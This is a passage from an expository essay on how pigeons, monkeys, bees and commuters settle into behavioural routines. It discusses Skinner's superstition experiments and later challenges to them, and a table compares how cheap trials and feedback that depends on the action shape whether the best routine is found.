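Later experiments complicate both accounts. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) first trained birds to peck or turn for food, then delivered the food every 15 seconds whatever the birds did. According to Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), pecking declined rapidly, although either accidental reward, if powerful, or a natural tendency to peck before food should have kept it going. Timberlake and Lucas regarded their own birds' circling as part of a pigeon's normal feeding behaviour, which could also explain Skinner's turning bird. Skinner was not persuaded. In a passage quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page on *Upon Further Reflection*, he reports repeating the demonstration many times and getting a "food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography".

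Whichever account is right, the birds didn't choose these routines for working better than the alternatives. On Skinner's account, the ritual depends on what the bird happened to be doing when food arrived. On Staddon and Simmelhag's, it comes from tendencies that probably help a pigeon find food elsewhere but are useless in a cage where food arrives at set times whatever the bird does.

### Why some cycles were better than others

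The table compares the cases. The counts for monkeys and bees treat the two directions round a loop as different.

| Case | Alternatives | Cost of a trial | Speed and quality of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, four dots | 6 loops | Slightly longer eye movements | Seconds, but very noisy | Both found the best loop |
| Monkeys, nine dots | 40,320 loops | Slightly longer eye movements | Seconds, but very noisy | One found the best, one the fifth best |
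| Bees, pentagon | 120 orders | A longer flight | Minutes, at the end of a trip | All seven found a best order |
| Bees, narrow hexagon | 120 orders | A longer flight | Minutes, at the end of a trip | One of six ever used a best order |
| Commuters | Probably a few sensible journeys | A possible late arrival | The same morning, but delays and crowding vary | Roughly one in 20 or fewer switched because of the strike |
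| Pigeons | Any action a bird can perform | A little effort | Seconds, but unrelated to the action | Rituals with no effect on the food |

The number of alternatives is a poor predictor of how good the final cycle will be. G found one of the best loops among 40,320, while some commuters overlooked a better journey among probably only a handful. The effort and risk of trying an alternative seem to matter more. A monkey's eyes never follow quite the same path twice, so the monkey keeps testing small variations without deciding to, and with almost no effort or risk. A commuter has to choose to experiment, and may arrive late as a result.

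Fast feedback helps only if it depends on what the agent did. The pigeons got food every 15 seconds, much sooner than a bee reaches the end of a trip, but the food came regardless of their ritual. A bird could have discovered that its ritual was useless by standing still for a few feedings. The monkeys' feedback was unreliable on any one trial, but it did depend on their scanning, and they had thousands of trials to learn from.

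The two bee layouts had the same number of possible orders for visiting the flowers, and the effort and feedback were similar, yet the results were very different. A preference for nearby flowers leads towards the best route in the pentagon but away from it in the hexagon. A bee that starts with this preference needs few trials in the pentagon, but in the hexagon it may have to give up several short flights at once before its whole trip gets shorter.
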